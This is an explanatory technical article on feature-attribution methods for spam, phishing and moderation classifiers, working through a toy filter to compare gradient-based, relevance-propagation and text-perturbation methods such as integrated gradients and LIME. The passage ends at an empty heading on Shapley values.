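# Feature attribution for text classifiers: finding which parts of a message drive a spam, phishing or moderation decision

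## Text classifiers and what it means to attribute a decision

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes. Spam and phishing filters sort email and text messages, moderation classifiers sort posts and comments, and prompt-injection detectors scan text for hidden instructions before it reaches a language model. Feature attribution gives each part of the input, called a feature, a number for its share in one such decision. A feature can be anything the classifier takes as input, such as a word, a phrase, a count of digits, a link or the sender's reputation. A positive number means the feature pushed the decision towards the class being explained, usually "spam", and a negative number means it pushed the decision away from that class.

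People mostly want attributions when a classifier makes a mistake. They need to find out which parts of a legitimate invoice caused a filter to flag it (a false positive), or what made a fraudulent message look harmless enough to get through (a false negative). Large language models can also filter messages, but small specialised classifiers remain attractive because they are faster. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives a typical delay of half a second to five seconds per decision for a generative model, compared with 10 to 70 milliseconds for a specialised one.

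### From message to decision

A filter first turns the message into features. It combines them into a single number, the log-odds score, converts the score into a probability, and compares the probability with a threshold. The score s and the probability p determine each other (the logarithm is the natural one):

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), and s = log(p / (1 − p))

A score of zero corresponds to a probability of 50 per cent, a score of 2 to 88 per cent and a score of −2 to 12 per cent. The curve flattens at both ends, so two extra points raise one message from 12 to 50 per cent but another only from 88 to 98. Most attributions therefore divide up the score rather than the probability.

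Whoever runs the filter chooses the threshold. *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering*, an early study of filters that learn from examples, treats blocking a legitimate message as generally the worse error, which argues for a high threshold. *Temporal Context-Aware Spam Detection Using Transformer-Based NLP Models* (Zeynalov and Mammadli, 2026) shows the effect of the threshold on a deployed filter that predicts whether phone carriers will flag an outgoing text message. The test used 10,000 messages that carriers had flagged and 10,000 that they had delivered. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter made 2,652 false positives and 872 false negatives. At 0.8, it made 1,024 false positives and 4,292 false negatives. Changing the threshold changes neither the model nor any attribution, so some complaints about a filter can't be resolved by examining its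 features.

The probability can also be inaccurate, and an attribution explains it either way. The same filter gave 244 messages a spam probability between 0.4 and 0.5, but the carriers had flagged only 23 per cent of them.

### Word-count filters and transformers

The older family of filters works on words and ignores most of their order. Naive Bayes, its best-known member, compares how often each word occurs in spam with how often it occurs in legitimate mail. *Pretzel* (2016), a paper on filtering encrypted email, sets out the algebra. If words occur independently of one another once the class is fixed, the score is a plain sum:

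score = log(P(spam) / P(legitimate)) + the sum, over the words in the message, of log(P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate))

In naive Bayes, a word ten times as common in spam as in legitimate mail adds the natural log of 10, or about 2.3, to the spam score. The method's assumption that words occur independently within each class is false. The review *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) gives the example of "special" and "offers", which appear together more often in spam than in legitimate mail. Naive Bayes still adds the full weight of both words, as if they were independent evidence.

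Logistic regression also adds up weights, but it fits them all at once, so words that often occur together can split the weight between them. In *Context-Aware Phishing Email Detection Using Machine Learning and NLP* (2026), it classified 95.41 per cent of 10,795 test emails correctly, against 93.86 per cent for naive Bayes. Instead of raw counts, many filters use TF-IDF values, which measure how often a term occurs in the message and are reduced for terms that occur in many messages. The filters in *X-MAP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of misclassified spam and phishing, use 7,000 TF-IDF values for word sequences, 3,000 for phrases, and 17 structural features such as average word length and the number of digits.

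The newer family consists of transformers, neural networks that split text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. For example, "scrolling" becomes "scroll" and "ing" with the vocabulary of BERT, the model that later ones followed (*Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*, 2020). Each token starts as a list of numbers, and each layer of the network mixes in information from the tokens on both sides. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained the network on large amounts of unlabelled text, then fine-tuned it by adding one output layer and training the whole network again on labelled examples. A classifier's output layer usually computes the score from the final numbers for a special marker at the front of the message.

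Readers need to know which class a positive score stands for before they can interpret an attribution. In one of their experiments, Zeynalov and Mammadli fine-tuned DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, with delivered messages coded as 1 and spam as 0. A positive attribution in that model counts towards delivery, the opposite of what most readers would assume.

Transformers can outperform older filters by less than one might expect. On 8,749 text messages, one transformer ranked a random pair of one spam and one delivered message correctly 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for logistic regression on TF-IDF values. The gap was smaller for phishing email. In *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026) measured 98.59 per cent accuracy for logistic regression and 99.04 per cent for DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on ordinary test data.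 The older filters therefore remain serious candidates and are far easier to explain.

### Exact attribution in a linear filter

Naive Bayes and logistic regression are both linear. Each feature contributes its weight times its value, and the score is exactly the sum of these contributions plus a constant.

Rule-based mail filters work in nearly the same way, though the points they add up are not log-odds. SpamAssassin's developers fitted default points for the open-source filter's rules with a perceptron, a simple learning procedure for linear classifiers, so that roughly one legitimate message in 2,500 reaches the default threshold of 5. The header that the filter adds to each message by default already provides most of an explanation, because it lists the total and the names of the matching rules, according to the SpamAssassin documentation.

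How much a feature contributes to a score depends on its value in the message as well as its weight. Rspamd, another open-source filter, comes with a worked example in which a message scores 14.88 points, just under the rejection threshold of 15. The rule with the largest weight is the verdict of a naive Bayes classifier, worth up to 5.1 points, but the filter scales it by the classifier's confidence, so it contributes 3.38. A link to a blocklisted domain has a weight of 5 and contributes all 5, more than any other rule. The size of a weight also depends on the feature's units. *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot* (Rousseeuw, 2024) opens with a formula that predicts a car's horsepower, where length in metres has a coefficient of −13.13 and engine displacement in cubic centimetres has one of 0.063. One extra metre subtracts about 13 horsepower, while 2,000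 extra cubic centimetres add 126. Similarly, in a spam filter, a small weight on the number of digits can affect a message's score more than a large weight on a word the message doesn't contain.

Even here, the attribution depends on the choice of baseline, the input that stands for "nothing there" and with which the message is compared. With a baseline of zero, an absent word contributes nothing. Rousseeuw instead measures each feature from its average, so the contribution is the weight times (value − average). If "meeting" has a weight of −2 and occurs in 30 per cent of messages, a message without it gets +0.6 points for lacking a word that often marks legitimate mail. In both versions the contributions add up exactly to a difference in score, measured from an empty message in the first and from an average message in the second.

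Exact attributions also have a limit when features overlap. Using 1,000 German loan applications, Rousseeuw replaced two inputs, the length of the loan and the number of clients responsible for it, with their sum and their difference. The predictions stayed the same, but the two new contributions were larger than the original ones and partly cancelled each other. Text filters can have a similar problem when two words nearly always occur together. Training may divide the weight between them in many ways with little effect on any decision, and the attributions are exact for whichever formula it produces.

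### A toy filter with an interaction

A purely linear filter has no way to give two words more weight together than the sum of their separate weights. The following one can, and it is small enough to check by hand:

score = −2 + free + prize + 4(free × prize) − 2(meeting)

Each word has a variable that is 1 if the message contains the word and 0 if not. The product of the variables for "free" and "prize" is 1 only when both words are present. An effect that features have together but not separately is called an interaction.

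| Words in the message | Score | Spam probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | −2 | 0.12 |
| free | −1 | 0.27 |
| prize | −1 | 0.27 |
| free, prize | 4 | 0.98 |
| meeting | −4 | 0.02 |
| free, meeting | −3 | 0.05 |
| prize, meeting | −3 | 0.05 |
| free, prize, meeting | 2 | 0.88 |

The last message scores 4 points more than an empty one. "Free" and "prize" add 1 point each on their own, "meeting" subtracts 2, and having "free" and "prize" together adds another 4. Attributing the score to individual words requires deciding which words get credit for the 4 points from that combination.

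| Way of sharing | free | prize | meeting | pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the 4 points equally | 3 | 3 | −2 | none | 4 |
| List the pair separately | 1 | 1 | −2 | 4 | 4 |
| Delete one word at a time and record the change | 5 | 5 | −2 | none | 8 |
| Use a message containing only "free" as the baseline | 0 | 5 | −2 | none | 3 |

All of these rows are arithmetically correct. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that a whole class of attribution methods differ only in how they distribute joint effects. Shapley values, which come from game theory, always split them equally. Integrated gradients, a method that uses the slope of the score, divides a product according to its exponents, which also gives an equal split in the toy filter. Interaction indices keep an entry for the pair. The last row of the table follows an example in *Local Additive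 Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) that uses the bare product of two features. Each feature gets half the credit from an empty baseline, but the second gets all of it if the first is already present. Sarpong and Commey call both answers valid relative to their baselines and conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method."

People want attributions for different purposes, so the choice between them is not arbitrary. An analyst who wants to know what would have got the message past the filter should delete words. Deleting either "free" or "prize" lowers the probability to 0.05. The changes sum to 8, but this does no harm because nobody needs to make both deletions. An engineer who wants to alter the filter should see the pair, because all 4 points come from it. The equal split is a reasonable convention for a single column of numbers that adds up to the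 total, but a reader of that column cannot tell the toy filter from a linear one with weights of 3.

Some deployed filters specify in their configuration how to report interactions between rules. Administrators of Rspamd can define a composite rule that fires when two other rules both match. By default, the filter then removes both rules' entries and their points, and lists the composite instead. In the toy filter, this would produce one entry of 6 points for "free and prize". Nobody has written down a transformer's interactions in this way, so they have to be inferred from the model's behaviour or internals.

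### One decision and the whole classifier

The toy filter's formula describes the whole classifier. The table of shares explains one decision and would look different for another message. If the message doesn't contain "prize", for example, the interaction contributes nothing. Researchers call the first description global and the second local, and the two are easy to confuse. In Rousseeuw's loan data, the purpose of the loan had the largest effect across all applications. But for one woman in her sixties who wanted a small loan to buy a television, the only thing that counted against her was the interest rate.

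To build a global list from local explanations, one must decide how to combine them. Zhang and colleagues multiply a feature's average contribution in the messages where it is active by, roughly, the square root of the share of messages where it is active. A word with a very large effect in three messages then ranks below one with a moderate effect in thousands. Someone looking for the cause of a rare error might want the opposite order.

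### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses "faithfulness" for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and "plausibility" for how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. For the three-word message, an explanation that gave 2 points each to "free" and "prize" and none to "meeting" would add up correctly and look sensible, but it would be wrong because "meeting" lowers the score. Conversely, a filter may have learned to flag a harmless footer because most of the spam in its training data happened to contain it. Such a cue, which predicts the label in the training data without being real evidence for it, is called a shortcut. The filter's owner needs a faithful explanation, which would highlight the footer even though most readers would find that absurd.

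Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing its faithfulness, because people who could recognise the right answer would not need the explanation. They also reject better performance on the user's task as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the classifier when the highlights looked sensible, and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the classifier's reasoning.

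It is less clear what should replace human judgement. For a linear or toy filter, one can compare an explanation with the filter's formula. For a transformer, researchers rely on indirect measures, each with its own assumptions, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful everywhere, so they propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given model and kind of input. They also point out that a heat-map, which colours each word by its attribution, assumes that the words contribute independently. This assumption fails for words such as "free" and "prize", because the effect of each depends on the other.

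### The order of work

The first step in explaining a filter is to compute attributions. These come from the model's gradients if its internals are open, and otherwise from perturbations, which are copies of the message with some words deleted or masked. Attribution methods disagree, so the scores need to be checked. One useful test is to plant a known shortcut in a classifier and see which method finds it. The features the filter relies on are worth listing only after this check, and for a deployed product, it may only be possible to identify them through queries.

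The next step is to investigate recurring errors. Attributions can suggest what a group of false positives has in common, but Sarpong and Commey warn against reading them as causal effects, which most methods do not measure without further assumptions. Confirming a suspected cause requires counterfactual edits, which are small rewrites that remove only that cue and keep the meaning and the correct label. If the decisions change, the filter's owner can repair it and test it again with the same edits. The last step is to report the result to analysts who must act on it and to users who want to know why their message disappeared.

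## Computing attributions from gradients

The gradient of a classifier's score shows how fast the score changes as each input number increases slightly. Standard software computes it for all inputs in a single backward pass through the network. In a linear filter, a feature's gradient is its weight, so multiplying the gradient by the feature's value gives its exact contribution to the score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call this product a reasonable starting point for neural networks too. Applying it to a transformer is more complicated because the inputs are words rather than numbers and the gradient varies with the input.

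### Reducing a gradient to one number per token

The transformer starts with an embedding for each token, which is a list of several hundred numbers. The gradient for a token is so a list of the same length, and there are several ways to condense it into one score. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compares the usual ones. Suppose a token's embedding has just two numbers, (2, −1), and its gradient is (0.5, −2).

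| Reduction | Calculation | Result | Keeps the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 0.5 + 2 | 2.5 | no |
| L2 norm | √(0.5² + 2²) | 2.06 | no |
| Mean | (0.5 − 2) / 2 | −0.75 | yes |
| Dot product with the embedding | 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−2) | 3 | yes |

The two norms measure how sensitive the score is to the token's embedding. A large norm for "invoice" in a flagged message could mean the word pushed the message towards spam or away from it. Norms can still be good at finding important words. The L2 norm did very well on BERT when Bastings and colleagues tested whether attribution methods could find planted shortcuts.

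The sign of the mean is hard to interpret. It shows whether the score would rise or fall if every number in the embedding increased by the same small amount, but no change of wording does this. The dot product, usually called gradient times input, estimates how far the score would fall if the embedding shrank to zero and the slope stayed constant. In the example, the mean and the dot product have opposite signs.

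The choice matters on real text. Using the same BERT classifier on one film review, Bastings and colleagues found that the token "eastwood" had the highest importance by the L2 norm and the lowest by gradient times input.

### Where gradient times input goes wrong

The toy filter adds 4 extra points when "free" and "prize" occur together, so the slope for each word depends on the other. Suppose each of the filter's three inputs can take any value from 0 to 1. When all three words are fully present, the slope for "free" is 1 + 4 × prize = 5, the slope for "prize" is also 5, and the slope for "meeting" is −2. Every input is 1, so these slopes are also the attributions. They sum to 8, although the score is only 4 higher than for the empty message, because the slopes for "free" and "prize" each include the whole interaction.

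These numbers match the effects of deleting one word at a time, but only because the toy filter's score is linear in each word taken separately. A curved function can produce the opposite error. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so gradient times input assigns nothing to the only feature. This flattening is called saturation. If a filter's score stopped rising after the second suspicious link, a message with five links would get an attribution of zero for its link count.

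### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope over the whole way from a baseline to the message:

attribution of input i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × the average, for α from 0 to 1, of ∂F/∂xᵢ at the point b + α(x − b)

Here F is the score, x the message, b the baseline, and α the fraction of the way from b to x. The user picks a baseline, constructs a series of points between it and the message, computes the gradient at each, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by x − b. For a transformer, the inputs are the individual numbers in the embeddings, so the user then adds up the results for each token.

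With an empty message as the baseline, the toy filter gives:

| α | Score | Slope for "free" | Slope for "prize" | Slope for "meeting" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 0.25 | −1.75 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 | 4 | −2 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | −2 |
| Average | | 3 | 3 | −2 |

Each input moves by 1, so the attributions are 3, 3 and −2. They sum to 4, which equals the rise in the score. This property is called completeness, and it holds for any differentiable score. At every point on the line, the score's rate of change is the sum of each input's slope times the total distance that input moves. Adding up these rates along the line gives the total change in the score, and adding up each input's terms separately gives its attribution. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness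 gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. Here, "free" adds 3 points to the score and "meeting" subtracts 2, as part of the net rise of 4.

In practice the average comes from a finite number of steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues take the gradient at the end of each one. With one step, the toy filter's attributions are 5, 5 and −2 again, because gradient times input is integrated gradients with a zero baseline and a single step. With 20 steps the total is 4.2, and with 100 it is 4.04. On real networks, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5 per cent of the true difference in score, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend always comparing the total with that difference and adding steps if the two don't match.

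Passing this check shows that the arithmetic is accurate, but other ways of dividing the score between the words would pass too. Raising "free" to 1 first and "prize" afterwards, instead of raising all three inputs together, would give "free" 1 point and "prize" 5, and the total would still be 4. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to features with identical roles and values.

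Shapley values also give equal credit in such cases, by averaging over every order in which the features could be added. The two methods agree on the toy filter but not in general. They disagree, for example, on a filter whose score is the smaller of two word counts, adapted from an example by Sundararajan and colleagues. If a message contains one "free" and three "prizes", integrated gradients gives all the credit to "free", because its count is the smaller one along the entire line. Shapley values give each word half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective".

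### Log-odds score or probability

Gradient methods explain a single number, as *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) notes, but a classifier usually produces several. Many transformers have one output for "spam" and another for "legitimate". The spam probability depends only on the difference between them, which is the log-odds score. Attributions computed from the spam output alone will miss words that raise the spam probability by lowering the "legitimate" output.

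Explaining the probability p instead of the score multiplies every gradient by p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 at a probability of 50 per cent, about 0.1 at 88 per cent and 0.001 at 99.9 per cent, so the gradients are tiny when the classifier is confident. For gradient norms and gradient times input, the factor is the same for every token in a message and does not change their ranking. For integrated gradients, the factor varies along the path from the baseline to the input, and points where the probability is near 50 per cent get the most weight. The toy filter's attributions become 0.55, 0.55 and −0.34, which sum to the rise in probability from 0.12 to 0.88. The attribution for "meeting" is now 62 per cent of that for "free" in magnitude, down from 67 per cent.

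Bastings and colleagues likewise found that switching from score to probability made a noticeable difference only to integrated gradients. Because probabilities flatten near 0 and 1, the score remains the better default.

### Which baseline stands for no text

In the toy filter, zero means that a word is absent, but an embedding of all zeros doesn't mean this because no token has that embedding. Sundararajan and colleagues still recommend it as the baseline for text, arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings. The alternatives are special tokens: the padding that brings short messages up to a common length, the token for unknown words, and the mask that hides words during BERT's first round of training.

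*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues for using the mask token as the baseline if the model was trained on masked text, because that training has taught it to treat a mask as missing information. Models that predict each token from the previous ones have no equivalent token, and zeros and padding are both unlike the inputs they were trained on. The argument applies less cleanly to a BERT spam filter because, as Bastings and colleagues point out when discussing another method, the mask isn't used during BERT's fine-tuning.

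There is also evidence against using a zero baseline. In Bastings and colleagues' nine tests on BERT, integrated gradients from a zero baseline found planted shortcuts exactly as often as gradient times input did, whether it took 100 steps or 1,000. A likely reason is LayerNorm, which rescales each token's numbers to a standard spread. BERT applies it directly to the embeddings, so halving them all changes almost nothing in later layers. Nearly every point on the line from zero would then be equivalent to the full message, and the score would change only in a tiny stretch next to zero that the steps mostly skip. The sum check should expose this problem. *Beyond Attention* (2026), which applied integrated gradients to a transformer for gut bacteria data, found much larger gaps in this check with an all-zero baseline than with one built from the model's own input encoding.

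Transformers add numbers encoding each token's position to its embedding, and a baseline can either keep or remove them. *BiPETE* (2025), a study of medical records, replaced the medical codes with padding but kept the timing information, so its attributions covered only the codes. The equivalent for email is to keep the positions and the markers at the start and end of the message. If a filter gives a baseline made of mask tokens a 70 per cent chance of being spam, the attributions explain only the difference between 70 per cent and the message's score.

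### Points between words

BERT has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, so only about 30,000 points in its embedding space represent tokens. A point halfway between the embeddings of the mask token and "prize" doesn't represent any word. Integrated gradients averages gradients from many such points, where the classifier may not behave sensibly because it was never trained on them. Sundararajan and colleagues worry that Shapley values rely on artificial inputs that mix parts of the message with parts of the baseline, but the same objection applies to their own method, integrated gradients.

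Some variants bend the path to stay near real words. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) selects intermediate points close to actual word embeddings, while keeping each number moving steadily from its baseline value to its final one. It outperformed ordinary integrated gradients and other gradient methods in eight of nine settings. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) selects the points differently and uses the mask as the baseline. Because their paths are not straight, both methods lose the guarantee of equal credit. They also solve only part of the problem, because a sequence of points that are each close to a real word is still not a message anyone would send.

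### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides the relevance it receives among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit's value of 4 came from contributions of 5 and −1, and its relevance is 8, the inputs get 10 and −2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, a rule called conservation, so the attributions for the tokens should add up to the score.

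*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows that gradient times input is a form of relevance propagation and that it breaks conservation in two parts of a transformer, attention and LayerNorm. Attention computes a token's new numbers as a weighted average over all tokens. The weights also depend on the tokens, so the calculation contains products, and gradient times input counts both factors in full, as it does with "free" and "prize". LayerNorm's output barely changes when a token's numbers are rescaled, so almost no relevance passes back through it. If the numbers have a variance of 1 and the constant that prevents division by zero is 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 of the relevance remains.

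Ali and colleagues' correction treats the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisor as constants when computing the gradient. It requires a few small changes to the network's code and no extra running time. To test it on a classifier for hateful tweets, they started with only unknown-word tokens and restored the real ones, most relevant first. The probability of the correct class, averaged over the restoration, was 0.838 with both corrections, 0.772 with plain gradient times input and 0.640 in random order. The LayerNorm correction alone reached 0.829.

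The correction has a drawback, which the toy filter illustrates. Suppose a network computes the interaction as "free" times a weight, where the weight is 4 if "prize" is present. With the weight held constant, "free" gets 5 points, "prize" 1 and "meeting" −2. The total is now a correct 4, but "prize" gets no credit for switching the weight on, even though deleting it would lower the score by 5. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) is about this kind of mismatch. If the network used "free" to set the weight instead, the two words would swap attributions, although the filter's decisions would be identical. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two equivalent networks for which standard LRP likewise gives different attributions. They consider this a serious defect, which integrated gradients doesn't have.

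Researchers have nevertheless continued to develop relevance propagation. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses the rules of AttnLRP, a 2024 extension designed for attention. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) propagates relevance through the record of operations that the software already keeps for computing gradients, so the method doesn't need a separate version for each type of network.

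### Contrasting a message with its opposite

Activation-based methods use each layer's activations, the numbers it produces for each token, instead of only the embeddings. The basic version multiplies the activations by their gradients. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) applied this version and five other layer-level methods to language models. Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, argue that activations also carry much information unrelated to the class being explained. When a BERT classifier judged the review "It is very slow." to be negative, an earlier activation-based method, AttCAT, failed to pick out "slow".

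Contrast-CAT subtracts the activations of a reference text, which must be a training example with a probability below 0.001 for the class in question. For a flagged email, this would be a message that the filter considers clearly legitimate. The method then goes through these steps:

1. At every layer, it takes the difference between each token's activation and the activation at the same position in the reference.
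2. It multiplies the difference by the gradient, adds up the result for each token, and weights it by the attention that the token receives.
3. It sums over the layers, which gives one set of attributions, and repeats the process with 30 references.
4. It tests each set by deleting the highest-ranked tokens one by one, keeps the sets that lower the classifier's probability most, and averages them.

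The subtraction resembles a single step of integrated gradients with real text as the baseline. But the method takes gradients only at the message, so the attributions need not sum to the difference in score between the message and the baseline. Pairing tokens by position is also rather arbitrary, because the fifth token of one email has no particular relation to the fifth token of another.

On four sets of reviews, deleting the tokens that Contrast-CAT ranked highest lowered BERT's probability by 0.696 on average, compared with 0.534 for the best of 11 other methods. Most of this lead comes from step 4, without which Han and colleagues report a drop of 0.556. That step selects attributions by nearly the same deletion test that the evaluation uses, so the lead overstates how much the contrast itself contributes. Deleting the lowest-ranked tokens first is a fairer test, and it lowered the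 probability by 0.075 for Contrast-CAT, compared with 0.107 for the next best method. The choice of reference also matters. On Amazon reviews, the drop from deleting the highest-ranked tokens was only 0.144, instead of 0.703, when the references came from the same class as the message. The comparison included neither integrated gradients nor Ali and colleagues' corrected propagation, so it doesn't establish that Contrast-CAT is better than either.

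### Access and cost

| Method | Gradient computations per message | Other requirements | What the attributions add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1 | none | nothing in particular |
| Gradient times input | 1 | none | the change in score, if the model is linear |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 or more | a baseline | the difference in score from the baseline |
| Relevance propagation | 1 | changes to the network's code, or its record of operations | roughly the score |
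| Contrast-CAT | 1 | activations and attention from every layer, stored references, many deletion tests | nothing in particular |

Contrast-CAT took 2.1 seconds per short review on Han and colleagues' hardware, which is fast enough for investigating a complaint but too slow for explaining every message as it arrives. Its stored references also take up more space with more classes and larger models.

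All five methods require a copy of the model that the user can run and differentiate. A team can use them on its own filter or on one with published weights, but not on a commercial service that returns only a verdict. For generative models, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) offers an intermediate option that needs only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. It compares the probability of a response given the full prompt with its probability when one token of the prompt could have been anything. Even these probabilities are easy to obtain only when the model runs locally, so most commercial filters have to be studied by changing the message and seeing how the output changes.

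## Computing attributions by changing the text

One can compute attributions without access to the model's internals by submitting altered copies of a message, recording how the output changes, and turning the changes into one number per word. According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), these methods differ in how they remove words, which output they record, and how they summarise the results from many copies. The toy filter is small enough to test on every possible copy, which makes it easy to see how the choice of summary affects the attributions.

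In the formulas below, u(S) is the classifier's output when only the words in the set S remain, and D is the set of all the words in the message.

### Leaving out one word at a time

The simplest procedure deletes each word in turn and records the drop in the output:

attribution of word i = u(D) − u(D without i)

As before, the message with "free", "prize" and "meeting" gets attributions of 5, 5 and −2, which count the 4-point interaction twice.

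Leave-one-out can miss words that matter when other words in the text would produce the same decision. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) discusses a classifier that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". If all three words are present, deleting any one of them changes nothing, so each gets an attribution of zero. If a scam email makes the same offer twice in different words, the words in both versions could also get zero.

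Leave-one-out is still useful for studying mistakes. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) deleted words from film reviews and measured the effect on the probability of the correct label. A negative score meant the model did better without the word. For one recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, deleting "revelatory" helped most. The word came from a negative review that called the film flat but praised one performance. Other words that hurt the model's predictions included sentiment words that only described the plot, and praise in ironic or hypothetical sentences. Li and colleagues also searched for the smallest set of words whose deletion changes the decision. In the restaurant example, this search would find "food" paired with either of the other two words. Deleting one word at a time misses these pairs.

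### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed deleting many words at once and fitting a simple model to the results. Their method, LIME, works as follows on a message with d different words:

1. It picks a random number s from 1 to d and deletes s random words, including every repetition of each.
2. It records the classifier's output for the shortened copy.
3. It gives the copy a weight that is higher the closer the copy is to the original.
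4. After many copies, 5,000 by default, it fits a linear model that predicts the output from which words remain.

The fit minimises this sum over all copies:

Σ weight × (output − b₀ − b₁z₁ − … − b_d z_d)²

Here zⱼ is 1 if word j remains and 0 if not, and its coefficient bⱼ is the word's attribution. LIME often keeps only a few words in the linear model to make the explanation easier to read. The weight depends only on the share of words deleted:

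weight = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²))

The bandwidth ν controls how quickly the weight falls. At the default of 0.25, a copy that has lost half its words still has a weight of 0.50, so even copies that differ considerably from the original message influence LIME's explanation.

The toy filter has only eight possible copies, so one can use each once instead of sampling. If all eight copies are weighted equally, the best-fitting linear model is −3 + 3 × free + 3 × prize − 2 × meeting.

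| Words kept | Score | Prediction of the linear model | LIME's default weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −2 | −3 | 0.0003 |
| free | −1 | 0 | 0.24 |
| prize | −1 | 0 | 0.24 |
| meeting | −4 | −5 | 0.24 |
| free, prize | 4 | 3 | 0.76 |
| free, meeting | −3 | −2 | 0.76 |
| prize, meeting | −3 | −2 | 0.76 |
| free, prize, meeting | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The linear model misses every score by exactly 1 point because it has no term for the interaction. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend estimating this kind of error and showing it to the user. An analyst who sees only the coefficients can't tell that the filter isn't linear.

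*Explaining by Removing* proves that changing the weights in this regression turns it into several other methods. On the toy filter, they give:

| Copies that count | free | prize | meeting | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight, equally | 3 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| All eight, with LIME's default weights | 4.1 | 4.1 | −2.0 | 6.2 |
| Only the full message and single deletions | 5 | 5 | −2 | 8 |
| Only the empty message and single words | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

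Adding "free" to a copy raises the score by 5 if the copy contains "prize" and by 1 if it doesn't. When all copies have equal weight, "free" gets the average, 3, because half of the copies contain "prize". Lightly changed copies usually still contain "prize", so giving them more weight moves the attribution towards 5, the leave-one-out value. If the only copies are the empty message and single words, "free" and "prize" never appear together, so neither word gets credit for their interaction.

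Ribeiro and colleagues also showed that LIME can expose a shortcut. They trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94 per cent of test examples right. LIME's explanation of one decision highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

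### What LIME's coefficients converge to

Because LIME samples at random, its coefficients vary from run to run. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of copies grows. Their guarantee is impractical because the number of copies it requires grows with d⁹ and with e^(10/ν²), which is e¹⁶⁰ at the default bandwidth. In their experiments, however, the coefficients were close to the predicted values across 100 runs with 5,000 copies each, on reviews with about 30 different words.

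Mardaoui and Garreau worked out those values for some simple classifiers:

- If the classifier checks for a single word, that word gets 1 and all others get 0.
- If it checks that several words are all present, those words get equal, large coefficients and the rest get values near zero. For p words in a long message with a wide bandwidth, their formula gives each word about 6 / ((p + 1)(p + 2)), which is a half for a pair and 0.3 for three words.
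- If it is linear in TF-IDF values, each word gets about 1.36 times its weight times its TF-IDF value.

The factor of 1.36 arises because the software rescales each message's TF-IDF values to a fixed overall length, so deleting some words raises the values of the others. The ranking of the words is still correct, but the coefficients are about a third too large as contributions to the score.

These results also show that in the restaurant example, with a wide bandwidth and a long review, LIME gives "food" about 0.7 and the other two words about 0.2 each, whereas leave-one-out gave all three zero. LIME's scores reflect the backup rule because many of its copies of the review lack "food".

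LIME's bandwidth is a weak point. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it, and in one of their examples the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They conclude that LIME gives meaningful explanations of simple classifiers, but this doesn't establish how it behaves on a transformer.

### Shapley values

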